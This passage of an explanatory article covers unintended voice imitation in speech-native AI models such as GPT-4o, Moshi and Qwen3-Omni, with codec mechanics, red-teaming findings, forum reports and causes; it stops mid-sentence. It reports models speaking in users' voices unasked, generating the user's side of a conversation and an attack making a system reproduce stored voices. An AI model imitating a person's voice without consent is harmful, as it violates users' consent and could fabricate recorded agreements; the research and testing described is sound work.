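# Unintended voice imitation and emotional outbursts in speech-native AI models

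## How speech-native models produce a voice

A speech-native model takes in and generates speech as audio, without passing everything through a written transcript. The best-known example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in 2024. Such a model can in principle speak in almost any voice, so its developer chooses an approved voice for the assistant, called a preset voice, and trains the model to stay in it.

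The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes rare cases during testing in which GPT-4o answered in the user's voice without being asked to. This is unintended voice imitation. An emotional outburst is an abrupt change to a strongly emotional delivery that neither the request nor the conversation explains. Speech-native models can also produce nonverbal sounds that nobody requested, such as laughter, a scream, music or noise. In all these cases, a transcript of the reply may look ordinary because the fault is in the sound.

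### Cascaded systems and speech-native models

Earlier voice assistants were cascaded systems, in which a speech recogniser turned the user's words into text, a separate text model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. If a woman with a cold irritably asked such an assistant for the nearest pharmacy, the synthesiser would receive only the text of the reply, such as "There is one on Mill Road". Her pitch, hoarseness and irritation would have been lost when the recogniser turned her speech into text. The synthesiser might garble a word or stress the wrong syllable, but it could not answer in her voice unless someone deliberately gave it a recording of her, which is known as voice cloning.

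A main complaint against cascaded systems is that converting speech to text loses information. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a speech-native model from the French laboratory Kyutai, lists emotion, accent and surrounding sounds among the losses. It also puts the typical delay of a cascaded system at several seconds, whereas people in conversation answer each other within a few hundred milliseconds. GPT-4o takes 320 milliseconds on average, according to OpenAI.

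In a speech-native model, the audio of the user's speech goes into the context, the running record from which the model predicts what comes next. This lets the model respond to both a worried tone and the words, as its designers intended. But it also gives the model a fairly detailed acoustic description of the user, which it can use when generating the assistant's voice.

### From sound to audio tokens

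Language models predict the next item from a finite list. This works well for text but not for digital recordings, which are long series of air pressure measurements, 24,000 per second in the systems described here. These systems therefore use a codec, a neural network that turns sound into audio tokens and back again. Each token is a discrete code that covers a fraction of a second.

Kyutai's codec, Mimi, is a useful example because more than one speech-native model appears to use it. The Chinese company Alibaba published its model Qwen3-Omni without the encoder that produced its training tokens. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, worked backwards from the released weights and found that the model's token tables match the first 16 of Mimi's 32 codebooks, layer by layer. None of the tables matched a control codec with the same architecture but different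 weights. Alibaba has not confirmed that it used Mimi, and Chen cannot rule out that the company altered the encoder somewhat, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

Mimi's encoder splits the waveform into 80-millisecond frames of 1,920 measurements each and compresses each frame into 512 numbers. The quantizer then replaces those numbers with references to codebooks, which are fixed lists of 2,048 typical patterns learned in training. It finds the pattern nearest to the frame and records its position in the list as the token.

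One pattern out of 2,048 gives a crude likeness, so the quantizer repeats the procedure on whatever is left over. If $r_k$ is the remainder on reaching codebook $k$, and $e_k^v$ is entry number $v$ in that codebook, then

$$q_k = \arg\min_v \lVert r_k - e_k^v \rVert, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - e_k^{q_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the token. A toy version with single numbers shows the idea. Take a frame with the value 7.3 and a first codebook containing 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second codebook containing −2, 0 and 2 supplies 2, which leaves 0.3. Two small integers (second entry, third entry) now stand for 7, and more codebooks would close the remaining gap.

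Qwen3-Omni uses 16 codebooks, so it needs 16 tokens for every 80 milliseconds of speech, or 200 per second. English speech transcribed as text takes only three or four tokens per second. Most of the extra tokens encode qualities of the voice that text leaves out.

The tokens have no labels showing what information they carry. Kyutai trained Mimi's first codebook, codebook 0, to agree with WavLM, an existing speech model whose representations follow linguistic content closely. On a test of distinguishing near-identical syllables such as "beg" and "bag", codebook 0 had an error rate of 23.3 percent without that training and 8.1 percent in the full design. The remaining codebooks supply the acoustic detail, including the speaker's timbre (the quality that makes two people sound different on the same note), pitch, emotional tone, the sound of the room and any music playing in it.

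The division between words in codebook 0 and the speaker in the others is loose. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*, a 2026 paper on controlling the melody of synthetic speech, points out that Mimi's acoustic codebooks start from the whole frame rather than from what codebook 0 missed, so they can encode linguistic content again. No codebook is reserved for the speaker's identity either, so a developer cannot remove it by blanking one out. The codes also vary with other properties of a recording. Chen found that adjusting recordings to a standard loudness changed 67 percent of the tokens in codebooks 1 to 4, and removing the upper frequencies changed 40 percent, even though the speaker and the words stayed the same.

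The last component, the decoder, turns tokens back into a waveform. Even with only eight codebooks, the result is close to the original. On average, listeners rated one version of Mimi 81.0 out of 100 for similarity to the source recording, and rated the untouched recordings 90.6.

### Predicting the next token

Once speech is a series of tokens, generating it works much as generating text does. For each position $s$ the network estimates

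$$P(U_s \mid U_0, \ldots, U_{s-1})$$

the probability of every possible next token $U_s$, given all those before it. For an audio token this means 2,048 probabilities. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to them, a step known as sampling. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.02, the second will still come up about once in fifty draws. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds, and at zero the likeliest token always wins.

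When Défossez and colleagues had Moshi generate both sides of phone conversations, raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.8 to 1.0 more than tripled the time the two voices overlapped. The overlap at 1.0 was closer to that in real calls, so developers who want natural conversation have a reason not to set the temperature very low.

Qwen3-Omni samples the tokens in each audio frame in order. Its main speech network predicts the token for codebook 0, and a smaller module predicts those for the other fifteen codebooks. A ten-second answer takes 125 frames, or 2,000 tokens, and each token becomes part of the context for later ones. This process doesn't compare the audio generated so far with the voice the developer intended unless the developer adds a separate check.

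Training determines which continuations a speech model treats as likely. Kyutai first trained Moshi on 7 million hours of audio, mostly English speech, with all the speakers in a recording mixed into one stream. To predict this audio well, a model must be able to continue in whatever voice is speaking and switch when another person starts talking. Later training adds a single, steady assistant voice on top of this ability.

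### What the speaking part receives of the user's audio

According to OpenAI, a single neural network processes all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, whether text, audio or images. The network that takes in the user's speech therefore also produces the reply, with no separate speech component. At every step of the reply, it has access to whatever its audio input preserves about the user's voice. OpenAI's account does not describe the codec or how the two speakers' audio is arranged in the context.

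Kyutai's Moshi distinguishes the two speakers by the position of their tokens. At each 80-millisecond step, the network takes in seventeen tokens: one for the text of its own speech, eight for its own sound and eight for the user's. Moshi uses eight of Mimi's codebooks, half as many as Qwen3-Omni. Both audio streams run all the time, and silence is encoded like any other sound, so the conversation is not divided into turns (uninterrupted contributions by the user or the assistant) in the usual sense. Moshi can therefore take in an interruption while it is talking.

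The speaking part of Moshi receives everything about the user that the codec preserves, and its context holds up to 3,000 steps of it, or four minutes. Kyutai trained the network to predict the user's tokens as well as its own, though in live use the software replaces the predictions for the user's stream with the real microphone audio. This matters for voice imitation because the weights that produce the assistant's voice have also learned how users sound, and the slot a token belongs in is what separates the two.

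Qwen3-Omni uses two networks. The Thinker takes in the user's speech and writes the reply as text, and the Talker turns that text into audio tokens. The Talker also receives features of the user's audio and the full conversation history, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025). In a cascaded system, the synthesiser receives only the language model's text.

Those features are not Mimi tokens but the output of a separate input encoder. About 90 percent of that encoder's training data was for speech recognition, which requires getting the words right regardless of who says them. The Qwen Team evidently expects the features to keep some of the speaker's identity, though such training might remove much of it, because one of its stated reasons for passing them on is to preserve prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and timbre when the model translates speech. To preserve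 a speaker's timbre, the Talker has to receive some information about it. The split between Thinker and Talker has a clear safety benefit, since a filter can inspect or replace the Thinker's text before the Talker voices it, but such a filter checks only the wording.

Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the division between Thinker and Talker. The Talker works from the earlier text, the representations of the user's audio and video, and the reply as the Thinker writes it. It adjusts loudness, prosody and emotion to the conversation, so the emotional tone of the output depends on the user's input by design.

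### Supplying the preset voice

A network that can produce many voices needs a signal for which one to use. OpenAI puts a sample of the voice in GPT-4o's system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, and trained the model on answers in that voice. The context of a spoken chat therefore contains at least two voices, the sample and the user's, and the model must have learned which one to continue.

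Qwen3-Omni uses a speaker id instead. The operator names a voice, such as Ethan or Chelsie, and the Talker produces it. The sound of each voice is stored in the network's weights, and the id only selects it. Chen demonstrated this by retraining the Talker on about 23 minutes of speech from each of two new people, using the ids of Chelsie and another preset, Aiden. Afterwards, the Talker produced the new people's voices when given those ids.

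Qwen3.5-Omni gives the Talker its own system prompt, which can contain a written description of a voice or a sequence of audio tokens from a recording. The Qwen Team prefers this to the more conventional speaker embedding, which it says can carry less detail. The same prompt lets users clone a voice from a sample they provide. An approved voice and a cloned one can therefore reach the Talker in the same way, and they differ in who supplied the recording and with whose permission.

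Moshi has no such slot. Kyutai recorded one actor performing monologues in more than 70 speaking styles, generated synthetic speech based on those recordings, and trained the model on it to give the assistant its voice.

### Scoring how alike two voices are

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording so that recordings of the same person point in nearly the same direction, whatever the person is saying. Speaker similarity is a score for how alike two voices are, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $a$ and $b$:

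$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries. In an example with three, the preset voice is (3, 4, 0), the model's reply is (4, 3, 0) and the user's voice is (0, 3, 4). Each list has length 5 as a vector. The reply scores (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 against the preset voice and (0 + 9 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.36 against the user, so the model has stayed in its own voice.

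A similarity score is hard to interpret on its own because each embedding network spreads voices out differently. A score of 0.8 may indicate the same person in one network and only a somewhat similar voice in another. A reference point makes the score easier to interpret. Défossez and colleagues used two, testing whether a segment of Moshi's speech was closer to an earlier segment of Moshi's speech or to the user's.

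The new English voice in Chen's retrained Qwen3-Omni was stable when questions came as text. When they came as spoken English, its similarity to its own earlier answers fell from 0.995 to 0.81, which is a real change in the score. Chen attributes this to retraining with only one new speaker per language, which tied the voice more to the language of the prompt than to the speaker id. Because someone outside Alibaba modified the model, the result is not evidence of a fault in the version Alibaba released. It is still a clear case of voice drift, the movement of a model's voice away from the preset towards any other voice. The English voice moved towards the Chinese speaker from the same retraining, not towards the user, so a test that looked only for the user's voice could have missed it.

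## Speaking in the user's own voice: what was reported and why it matters

OpenAI found unintended voice imitation while red teaming GPT-4o, a process in which people tried to make the model fail so that engineers could deal with the faults before the voice mode reached customers. More than 100 outside testers took part between early March and late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages, represented 29 countries and had backgrounds ranging from linguistics and biometrics to law and child safety. They were asked to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards as engineers added them. The topics they covered included impersonation and fraud.

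The work ran in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single turn |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single and multiple turns |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safety measures | Multiple turns |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Multiple turns in real time |

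The numbers of testers in each phase add up to 170, so some testers presumably took part in more than one. Through Phase 3, they used an internal tool to talk to the model. In Phase 4, they used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, much as a customer would.

Human listeners mattered here because most of OpenAI's automated tests did not assess how the answers sounded. Those tests gave GPT-4o questions in synthetic speech and scored only the text of its replies. OpenAI acknowledges that text does not show when a reply is in the wrong voice, and for voice generation it evaluates the audio directly.

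### The "No!" clip

OpenAI says the imitation occurred in "rare instances", but it doesn't give a count, the number of hours tested or the phase in which the instances occurred. Even a count would be a poor guide to how often the imitation happens in ordinary use. Testers look for failures, which should turn up more of them, but they may seldom have tried some of the conditions that ordinary users encounter. OpenAI linked some instances to short, often inaudible messages from users in noisy places, such as a car.

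OpenAI published one example, a short recording in the web version of the system card. According to the caption, the model bursts out "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes a male voice that turns into a copy of the user's in the middle of an answer. heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* interprets the "No!" as a firm reply to something the tester had said, whereas OpenAI's caption treats it as an outburst. Neither interpretation explains why the voice then changed. OpenAI gave no speaker similarity score for the clip, so the likeness was judged by ear, though the journalists who described it did not doubt it. The paper version of the card includes the sentence about rare instances but not the clip or the note about noisy places.

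### What counts as unintended voice imitation

Whether a reply counts as unintended voice imitation depends on whose voice it uses and whether anyone requested it. "Unintended" means that neither the user nor the developer intended the imitation, whether or not the model had any purpose in doing so.

Four other behaviours are easy to confuse with unintended imitation of the user's voice. Suppose the preset voice is a bright female one and the user is a man with a deep, gravelly voice.

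- **Requested cloning.** He supplies a recording and asks the system to read a bedtime story in his voice. The result sounds like him because he asked for it. Qwen3.5-Omni offers this as a feature.
- **A switch to another preset voice.** The reply comes out in a different approved voice, perhaps a deep male one. It may resemble him by accident, but it matches a voice the developer chose, and another user would hear the same one.
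- **Voice drift.** Over several sentences the female voice grows lower and rougher. If this goes on until the voice is his, it has become imitation. The change in the GPT-4o clip was abrupt.
- **Matching pace or pitch.** He talks slowly and quietly, and the assistant slows down and lowers its pitch. People do this to each other all day. The timbre is still that of the preset voice, so a friend of his listening in would not mistake the assistant for him.

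### Hard cases

A voice halfway between the preset and the user is hard to classify because it can closely match both. In the earlier toy example of speaker similarity, the preset voice is at (3, 4, 0) and the user is at (0, 3, 4), and their similarity is 0.48. A voice exactly between them, at (3, 7, 4), scores 37 / (8.6 × 5) = 0.86 against each. With a threshold of 0.8, a check for similarity to the preset would accept this voice, while a check for similarity to the user would report imitation.

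A voice that blends the preset with the user's is better called voice drift. It becomes imitation when it is closer to the user's voice than to the preset and close enough that someone who knows the user would mistake it for theirs. The first condition is not enough by itself, because a stranger's voice can happen to be closer to the user's than to the preset. Blends of this sort seem to occur. In *Gemini TTS ignores per-speaker voice settings in multi-character prompts*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who generate dialogues with Google's speech synthesiser complain that characters' voices blend into one another.

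Copying a user's accent is different from imitating the user's voice, because many people share an accent. If the preset voice takes on a Glasgow accent with a user from Glasgow, the speaker hasn't changed. Accents can also go wrong without any copying, as when testers heard GPT-4o use a non-native accent in languages other than English. Still, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to hedge when asked to identify a speaker's accent, partly because such inferences could help surveillance. An assistant that slips into the user's accent reveals the same inference without being asked, and the user may well hear it as mockery.

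A model asked to repeat a sentence may also copy the speaker's voice. For example, a language learner says "repeat after me" and reads out a line, and the model repeats it in the learner's own voice. This counts as unintended imitation because the learner asked only for the words. If the learner had said "say it exactly the way I said it", the request would be ambiguous, but a developer that permits only preset voices would still treat the result as a failure.

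There is some evidence that models reproduce a speaker's voice when they repeat the words. *Beyond Text* (2025) examines systems that look up stored recordings and pass them to a model. The researchers attacked one such system to make it reproduce the recordings, then tried to identify the speakers by comparing its output with 1,000 candidate recordings. The true speaker was among the closest 3 candidates in 11 cases, the closest 10 in 20 cases and the closest 100 in 79 cases. Guessing would put about 33 times as many speakers in the top 100 as in the top 3. Here the ratio was about 7, so the output did retain something of the speaker. The researchers conclude that an attacker could "reliably infer" identity, which seems too strong for these numbers. Their comparison used a simple average of the sound's spectrum, which reflects the microphone and the room as well as the voice. The voices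 belonged to people in a database, not to the user, and those people had even less say over how their voices were used.

Developers can also intend voice imitation. The Qwen Team wants its model to preserve a speaker's timbre when it translates speech, so a user who asks for a French translation and hears it in her own voice is hearing intended behavior. Whether she agreed to that use of her voice is a separate question.

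### Reports from other products

Few first-hand reports exist outside GPT-4o's pre-release testing. Those described here involve later OpenAI models and Google models. None can be confirmed as imitation of the user's voice, and most fit one of the related behaviours.

In *Realtime API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking two preview models from December 2024 to answer in Hindi. The pitch changed partway through a reply, sometimes enough to turn a female voice into a male one. The cause could be a switch to another preset voice or severe drift, and the developer doesn't suggest that the new voice was the user's.

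Two other threads on the same forum describe stranger incidents. In *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, a developer received a speech about a promotion at work and a wish that "Dad" could be there to share it, in an unrelated conversation. The last part repeated five times. The developer had also noticed the style of the voice changing suddenly between replies. In *Hallucination from Realtime audio API*, a developer heard someone announce a place on an art program and worry about moving away from home. The developer had heard the same speech before, and it never appeared in the transcript. Both speeches sound like things a user would tell an assistant, so the model seems to have produced the user's side of the conversation. They would count as imitation if they were in the user's voice, but neither account identifies the voice as the user's.

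Google's models have drawn complaints that preset voices drift or change. *Turkish voice degrades to robotic tone in 12-2025 model*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that a Turkish voice started out natural and turned raspy and mechanical after three or four sentences. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live's voices don't sound like they should* describes a British preset voice, Capella, whose speech has changed markedly since its introduction, and mentions reports of other voices switching between preset accents from week to week. The Gemini Live changes look like a side effect of model updates, and they affect every user of the voice.

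The shortage of reports is only weak evidence that models have stopped imitating users. A caller who hears their own voice for a second may mistake it for an echo on the line. A developer may also run an output classifier, a separate model that checks the generated audio and can stop it. In that case, the user may notice only that the conversation dropped.

### Reactions in August 2024

OpenAI published the system card on 8 August 2024, when only a small group of paying customers had the voice mode. On the same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote on his blog that the model created interesting new categories of risk, especially in audio. Much of the press focused on the clip. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People's Voices Without Their Permission*, called the incident a "breach of consent". He also repeated a joke by Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed,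 that OpenAI had leaked the plot of the next season of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* treated the incident more as a curiosity. heise found it uncanny but stressed that these were isolated cases.

Some coverage claimed more than OpenAI had. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* fairly calls imitation very unlikely but a real possibility, but then states that a noisy input triggered it. OpenAI had linked only some instances to such inputs, and heise noted that the company gave no reason for the case in the clip.

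Fright was a common reaction. Laptop Mag's writer went from excited to "terrified", at least in the headline. These journalists already knew about the clip when they listened to it, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a person would feel on hearing it without warning. Android Authority's *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family* describes a closer parallel, though it doesn't involve imitation. A parent reported that an Alexa speaker made guttural sounds for a few seconds while counting to 40 with the children, which scared them, and that the family then unplugged every Alexa speaker in the house. The outlet's staff could not reproduce the sounds, and the story rests mainly on a video and a post on Reddit.

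### Consent to the use of one's voice

People who talk to a voice assistant agree, at least implicitly, to let it process their speech in order to answer, but not to let it speak in their voice. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that converse by voice, treats consent as necessary at every stage, from capturing a voice to storing, reusing and deleting it. On that view, imitation is an unapproved reuse of the user's voice, even if the system keeps no recording after the call and only the user hears it.

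The privacy problem may begin before a model imitates anyone. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, hold information about the speaker's identity in their internal states. It argues that under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the mere presence of this information is a compliance risk, even if no one exploits it. This is an engineering team's reading of the law, and a strict one, since a model that listens to speech can hardly avoid taking in some trace of the speaker. Still, the user's voice is in the system throughout the conversation, and imitation makes that audible.

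### Impersonation

OpenAI's main worry about voice generation is deliberate misuse, in which someone gives the model a clip of another person and has it speak as them to commit fraud or spread false information. Fraudsters already do this with other tools. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) opens with the case of Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, who was in fact at work, and played a recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro wired him $5,400.

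A criminal who wants to clone a voice gains nothing new from an accidental imitation, because cloning tools are easy to get and need only a few seconds of recorded speech. The GPT-4o clip showed that a widely used assistant had the same ability and that its training did not fully suppress it. If the restriction to preset voices failed altogether, the assistant would be a cloning tool as well.

The risk is more direct when someone other than the user hears the audio or relies on it later. For example, a phone company's voice agent could ask a customer to confirm a new contract and then, through the same fault, produce a "yes" in the customer's voice. The recording would contain an agreement the customer never gave. No public report describes such a case, but companies do use recorded calls as proof of what people agreed to.

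Listeners also have fewer clues than they once did that a voice is artificial. Croucher (2026) argues in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone* that people used to know at once from a robotic voice that they were talking to a machine. The article discusses Dessa, a speech model from Jack Dorsey's company Block that laughs in mid-sentence and murmurs along while the other person talks. Block says that it trained Dessa only on recorded human conversation. Dessa is a research preview, and Block chose the demonstrations, so its everyday behaviour may be less convincing.

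### Are people more easily persuaded by voices like their own?

Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, led a study of whether people find a voice more persuasive when it resembles their own, published in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2026. *UC research*, a news article from the university, describes three parts of the study.

Hyun's team analyzed more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons of *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. The team used software to measure how close each entrepreneur's timbre was to the investors', and related this to whether the pitch succeeded. The team also analyzed more than 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. It had no recordings of the potential backers, so it measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice. In four experiments, participants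 then listened to advertisements in voices that were more or less similar to ones they knew.

Similar voices did better in all three parts. According to the University of Cincinnati, an average-sounding voice raised a Kickstarter campaign's "success rate by hundreds of dollars per contributor", but this confuses a rate with a sum of money, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The television and Kickstarter data alone can't show that the voice caused the success, because an investor and an entrepreneur who sound alike may also come from the same region or the same sort of school. Hyun told Nautilus that the effect of timbre remained after the team controlled for gender and pitch. The experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researchers could vary the voice themselves.

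These findings apply poorly to the "No!" clip. Hyun said the AI voices in the experiments never sounded exactly like the participant, and she expects a voice too close to one's own could seem creepy. The advertisements kept one voice throughout, whereas GPT-4o changed voice mid-sentence, which draws attention to the voice. Hyun also said similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to judge what they hear. Someone using ChatGPT knows what is talking and usually has a reason to trust or doubt it.

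Quiet voice drift towards the user is a better fit, because an assistant whose voice moved slightly towards each user's and stayed there would resemble the experimental voices quite closely, and few users would notice. A company could also do this on purpose, and Nautilus raises the possibility of advertisements in a voice modelled on the customer's own. The article claims that no regulations prevent companies from saving voice samples for this use, which is doubtful for Europe, given the GDPR.

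OpenAI separately tested the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice with over 3,800 participants in US states where the Senate race was not close. The model's audio clips moved people's opinions 78 percent as much as clips of a human speaker, and conversations with the model had 65 percent of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, both effects were close to zero, at 0.8 percent for conversations and −0.72 percent for clips. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk for persuasion. The study compared the model with a human, so it didn't test whether a voice more like the listener's would have been more persuasive.

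### The case that it hardly matters

One could accept all of this and still think the problem is small. The documented cases occurred in testing, with testers whose job was to find faults. Users know their own voices, and in a private conversation nobody else is there to be fooled. OpenAI says that its classifier ends the conversation when the voice departs from the preset, and rates the remaining risk as "minimal". Willison told the news site Ars Technica, in a remark relayed by Tangermann, that OpenAI had "a really robust brute force protection in place", and he was more annoyed that the company had stopped the model from singing.

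For a private chat with GPT-4o while the classifier is working, this is probably right. Hearing one's own voice for a second or two is unpleasant but mostly does no further harm. The argument depends on the classifier, though, because rarity alone offers less protection at scale. If one reply in ten million came out in the user's voice and a service gave 50 million replies a day, five people a day would hear it. OpenAI has published no rate to compare with this hypothetical one. The argument also doesn't apply to a developer who releases a similar model without a voice check, or to a recorded call that someone else will later play back.

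## Why a model can slip into the user's voice

OpenAI has not published a cause for GPT-4o's imitations, so any explanation is an inference from how such models work and from experiments on other systems. The most likely explanation combines three claims. A model trained to continue audio also continues the speaker's voice. In a spoken conversation, the audio it continues includes the user's voice. The model sometimes confuses the user's turn with its own, so it predicts what the user would say next instead of answering. Several experiments support the first claim. How much of the user's voice reaches the model depends on its design, and the evidence that GPT-4o confused turns is circumstantial.

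### Continuing speech means continuing the speaker

Google researchers showed early on that a model that only predicts the next audio token will keep the voice it is given. In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts, then played it three seconds of speech from a person absent from its training data and had it generate the next seven. They did not instruct it to keep the voice. A separate classifier, trained to tell 291 speakers apart, identified the speaker of the prompt from the generated seven seconds alone in 92.6 percent of cases.

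A control experiment showed that the voice came from the prompt's acoustic tokens, which carry the sound. AudioLM also uses semantic tokens, which mostly carry the words. When the researchers supplied only the semantic tokens of a recording, the model spoke the same words in other people's voices, and the classifier matched the original speaker just 3.2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent for guessing. Three seconds of acoustic tokens were enough to reproduce the speaker's voice.

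Ten listeners judged whether ten-second speech clips were real throughout or generated after the third second. There were 100 clips, half of each kind. The listeners were right in 51.2 percent of 1,000 ratings, which is statistically no better than chance.

The AudioLM team also tried a model that used only acoustic tokens. Given four seconds of speech, it kept the speaker's voice and the sound of the room, but its words were close to babbling. Keeping a voice seems easier to learn than making sense, which may be why so many speech models can do it. However, each of AudioLM's test recordings had a single person reading aloud, so continuing in the same voice was nearly always the right prediction, which it often isn't in a conversation.

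A few months later, Microsoft used continuation to clone voices. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a system that reads any text aloud in the voice of a three-second recording. The model receives the phonemes (the basic speech sounds) of the recording, then those of the new text, then the audio tokens of the recording. Because that audio already covers the recording's phonemes, the model continues with audio for the new text, in the same voice. VALL-E also reproduced any anger in the speaker's voice and the echo of the room.

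The researchers didn't mark where a prompt ended when they trained VALL-E, so every stretch of audio served as the prompt for whatever followed it. That suits a voice-cloning tool, but a voice assistant needs to distinguish a voice it should copy from one that only came earlier, because the most recent voice in its context usually belongs to the user.

Cloning systems can learn such a boundary. *MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts two recordings into the context of one token-predicting model, a reference that supplies the voice and a source that supplies the words, and trains the model to say the source's words in the reference's voice. To make the training data, the team took a real recording of one person and had a synthesiser read the same words in someone else's voice. The model learned to turn the synthetic version back into the real one, using another recording of the first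 person as its reference. It did this 8.5 million times, on about 18,000 hours of speech.

MimicLM's output scored 0.601 for speaker similarity to the reference, not far below the best rival system's 0.652, and human listeners rated its likeness to the reference speaker higher, at 4.62 out of 5 against 4.32. The network has no special component for separating voice from words. It learned from examples which of the two voices to use, helped by the order of the recordings and a marker before the source.

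GPT-4o has much the same problem, since its context contains both the sample of the preset voice and the user's voice. OpenAI's definition of voice generation includes making a voice from a short clip, and the company names the voices of Advanced Voice Mode as a harmless use of that ability. The model therefore probably uses the same ability to produce the preset voice and to imitate the user by accident, so OpenAI could hardly train that ability away without losing its means of supplying the preset voice.

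Models trained on more data carry over more from a recording. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report from Xiaomi, describes a model pre-trained on more than 100 million hours of audio. It continues a short recording with the same speaker, rhythm and room sound, along with any applause, laughter or sighs. Given sixteen pairs of examples, it can also convert one voice into another, which Xiaomi had not trained it to do. The model could do almost none of this until it had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, and then its scores rose sharply. Xiaomi selected the continuations as demonstrations and did not score them, so they are weaker evidence than AudioLM's classifier test.

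### How much of the user's voice reaches the model

A model can copy a user's voice only if its input carries information about that voice. How much of the voice reaches the model depends largely on the tokens. Xiaomi compared codecs by encoding recordings, decoding them and measuring speaker similarity between the result and the original. On English speech, Xiaomi's own codec scored 0.85, Mimi scored 0.74 with eight codebooks (the number Moshi uses), and the tokeniser of GLM-4-Voice, another speech-native model, scored 0.12.

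GLM-4-Voice's tokens come from a speech recogniser, so they keep the words and drop most other information. If a model received the user's speech only in that form, it would have little of the user's voice to imitate. Xiaomi was comparing its own product with rivals, and poor reconstruction could also mean that the decoder fails to use information the tokens do contain. But the gap between 0.74 and 0.12 is too wide for that alone to explain.

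A well-trained model can keep its own voice even when information about the user's voice reaches it. Chen asked the unmodified Qwen3-Omni twenty questions as text and the same questions as speech, with the preset voice Aiden set to answer. Aiden's speaker similarity was 0.993 for the text questions and 0.994 for the spoken ones, so the input voice had almost no effect on the output voice.

The test was easy to pass. Twenty answers are too few to reliably catch a rare fault. If one answer in a hundred came out in the questioner's voice, there would still be about a four in five chance that none of the twenty did. The questions were also synthetic, spoken by the base model in one of its preset voices. Chen does not name the preset. If it was Aiden, the test could not have distinguished copying the questioner's voice from keeping a stable one.

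Chen's retrained version of the model behaved differently. When questions came as speech, the similarity score for its new English voice fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The answers moved almost all the way to the voice of the new Chinese speaker, a woman whose recordings scored 0.97 against them. Chen repeated the training with three different random seeds, and 59 of the 60 spoken English answers were closest to her voice. Training for two or four times as long didn't help, and at four times the model began to garble its words.

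Chen's explanation, that the model had tied each voice to a language, leaves open why an English question got the Chinese voice. The training prompts were written instructions to read a sentence aloud. A spoken question lacks that written cue, and the model may then have fallen back on the other voice it had learned. This last step is a guess, but Chen's further experiments support the link between voice and language. They used up to four speakers per language and compared each answer with real recordings of the intended speaker:

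| New speakers per language | Training | English voices when questions are spoken |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | Reading aloud, 400 steps per speaker | Drift in every repeat |
| One woman, one man | Reading aloud | The woman's voice drifts (0.864), the man's does not |
| One woman, one man | Half of the examples include a spoken question in the same language | The woman's voice stays (0.988) |
| Two women, two men | Reading aloud, 200 steps per speaker | Both women's voices drift (0.804 for one of them), the men's do not |
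| Two women, two men | Reading aloud, 400 steps per speaker | No drift (0.983, against 0.989 for text questions) |

For comparison, real recordings of a person scored between 0.953 and 0.970 against other recordings of the same person. With two women and two men per language, and enough training for each, the model could no longer get the voice right from the language alone.

The model moved towards a voice stored in its weights, so this was drift rather than imitation of the user. However, Chen's similarity network can barely distinguish the Chinese speaker from Chelsie, the preset from which the new women's voices started. If Chelsie also read out the questions, some of the movement could have been copying. The men's voices are a good argument against this, because they answered the same spoken questions as the women's and did not move, whereas a general tendency to copy the questioner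 should have shifted them too. But Chen points out that the men's voices also started from a different preset, so it is unclear why they stayed stable.

In this design, the user's audio can disturb the output voice, since the same questions given as text did not change it. But a voice in the context is not enough to make the model adopt it, because the unmodified model kept its preset voice and the modified one switched to a voice other than the user's. Qwen3-Omni is also a mild case, as its input encoder learned mainly to recognise words. Moshi receives the user's speech as codec tokens, which keep much more of the speaker's voice, and GPT-4o may be closer to Moshi in this respect.

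### How a few frames can settle the voice

Something more has to explain why a model usually ignores the user's voice and occasionally adopts it. The arithmetic of prediction gives a fairly good idea of how this could happen. At every step, the model spreads its probability over all the possible next tokens, and some of these suit the preset voice better while others suit the user's. The total for any token can be split by voice:

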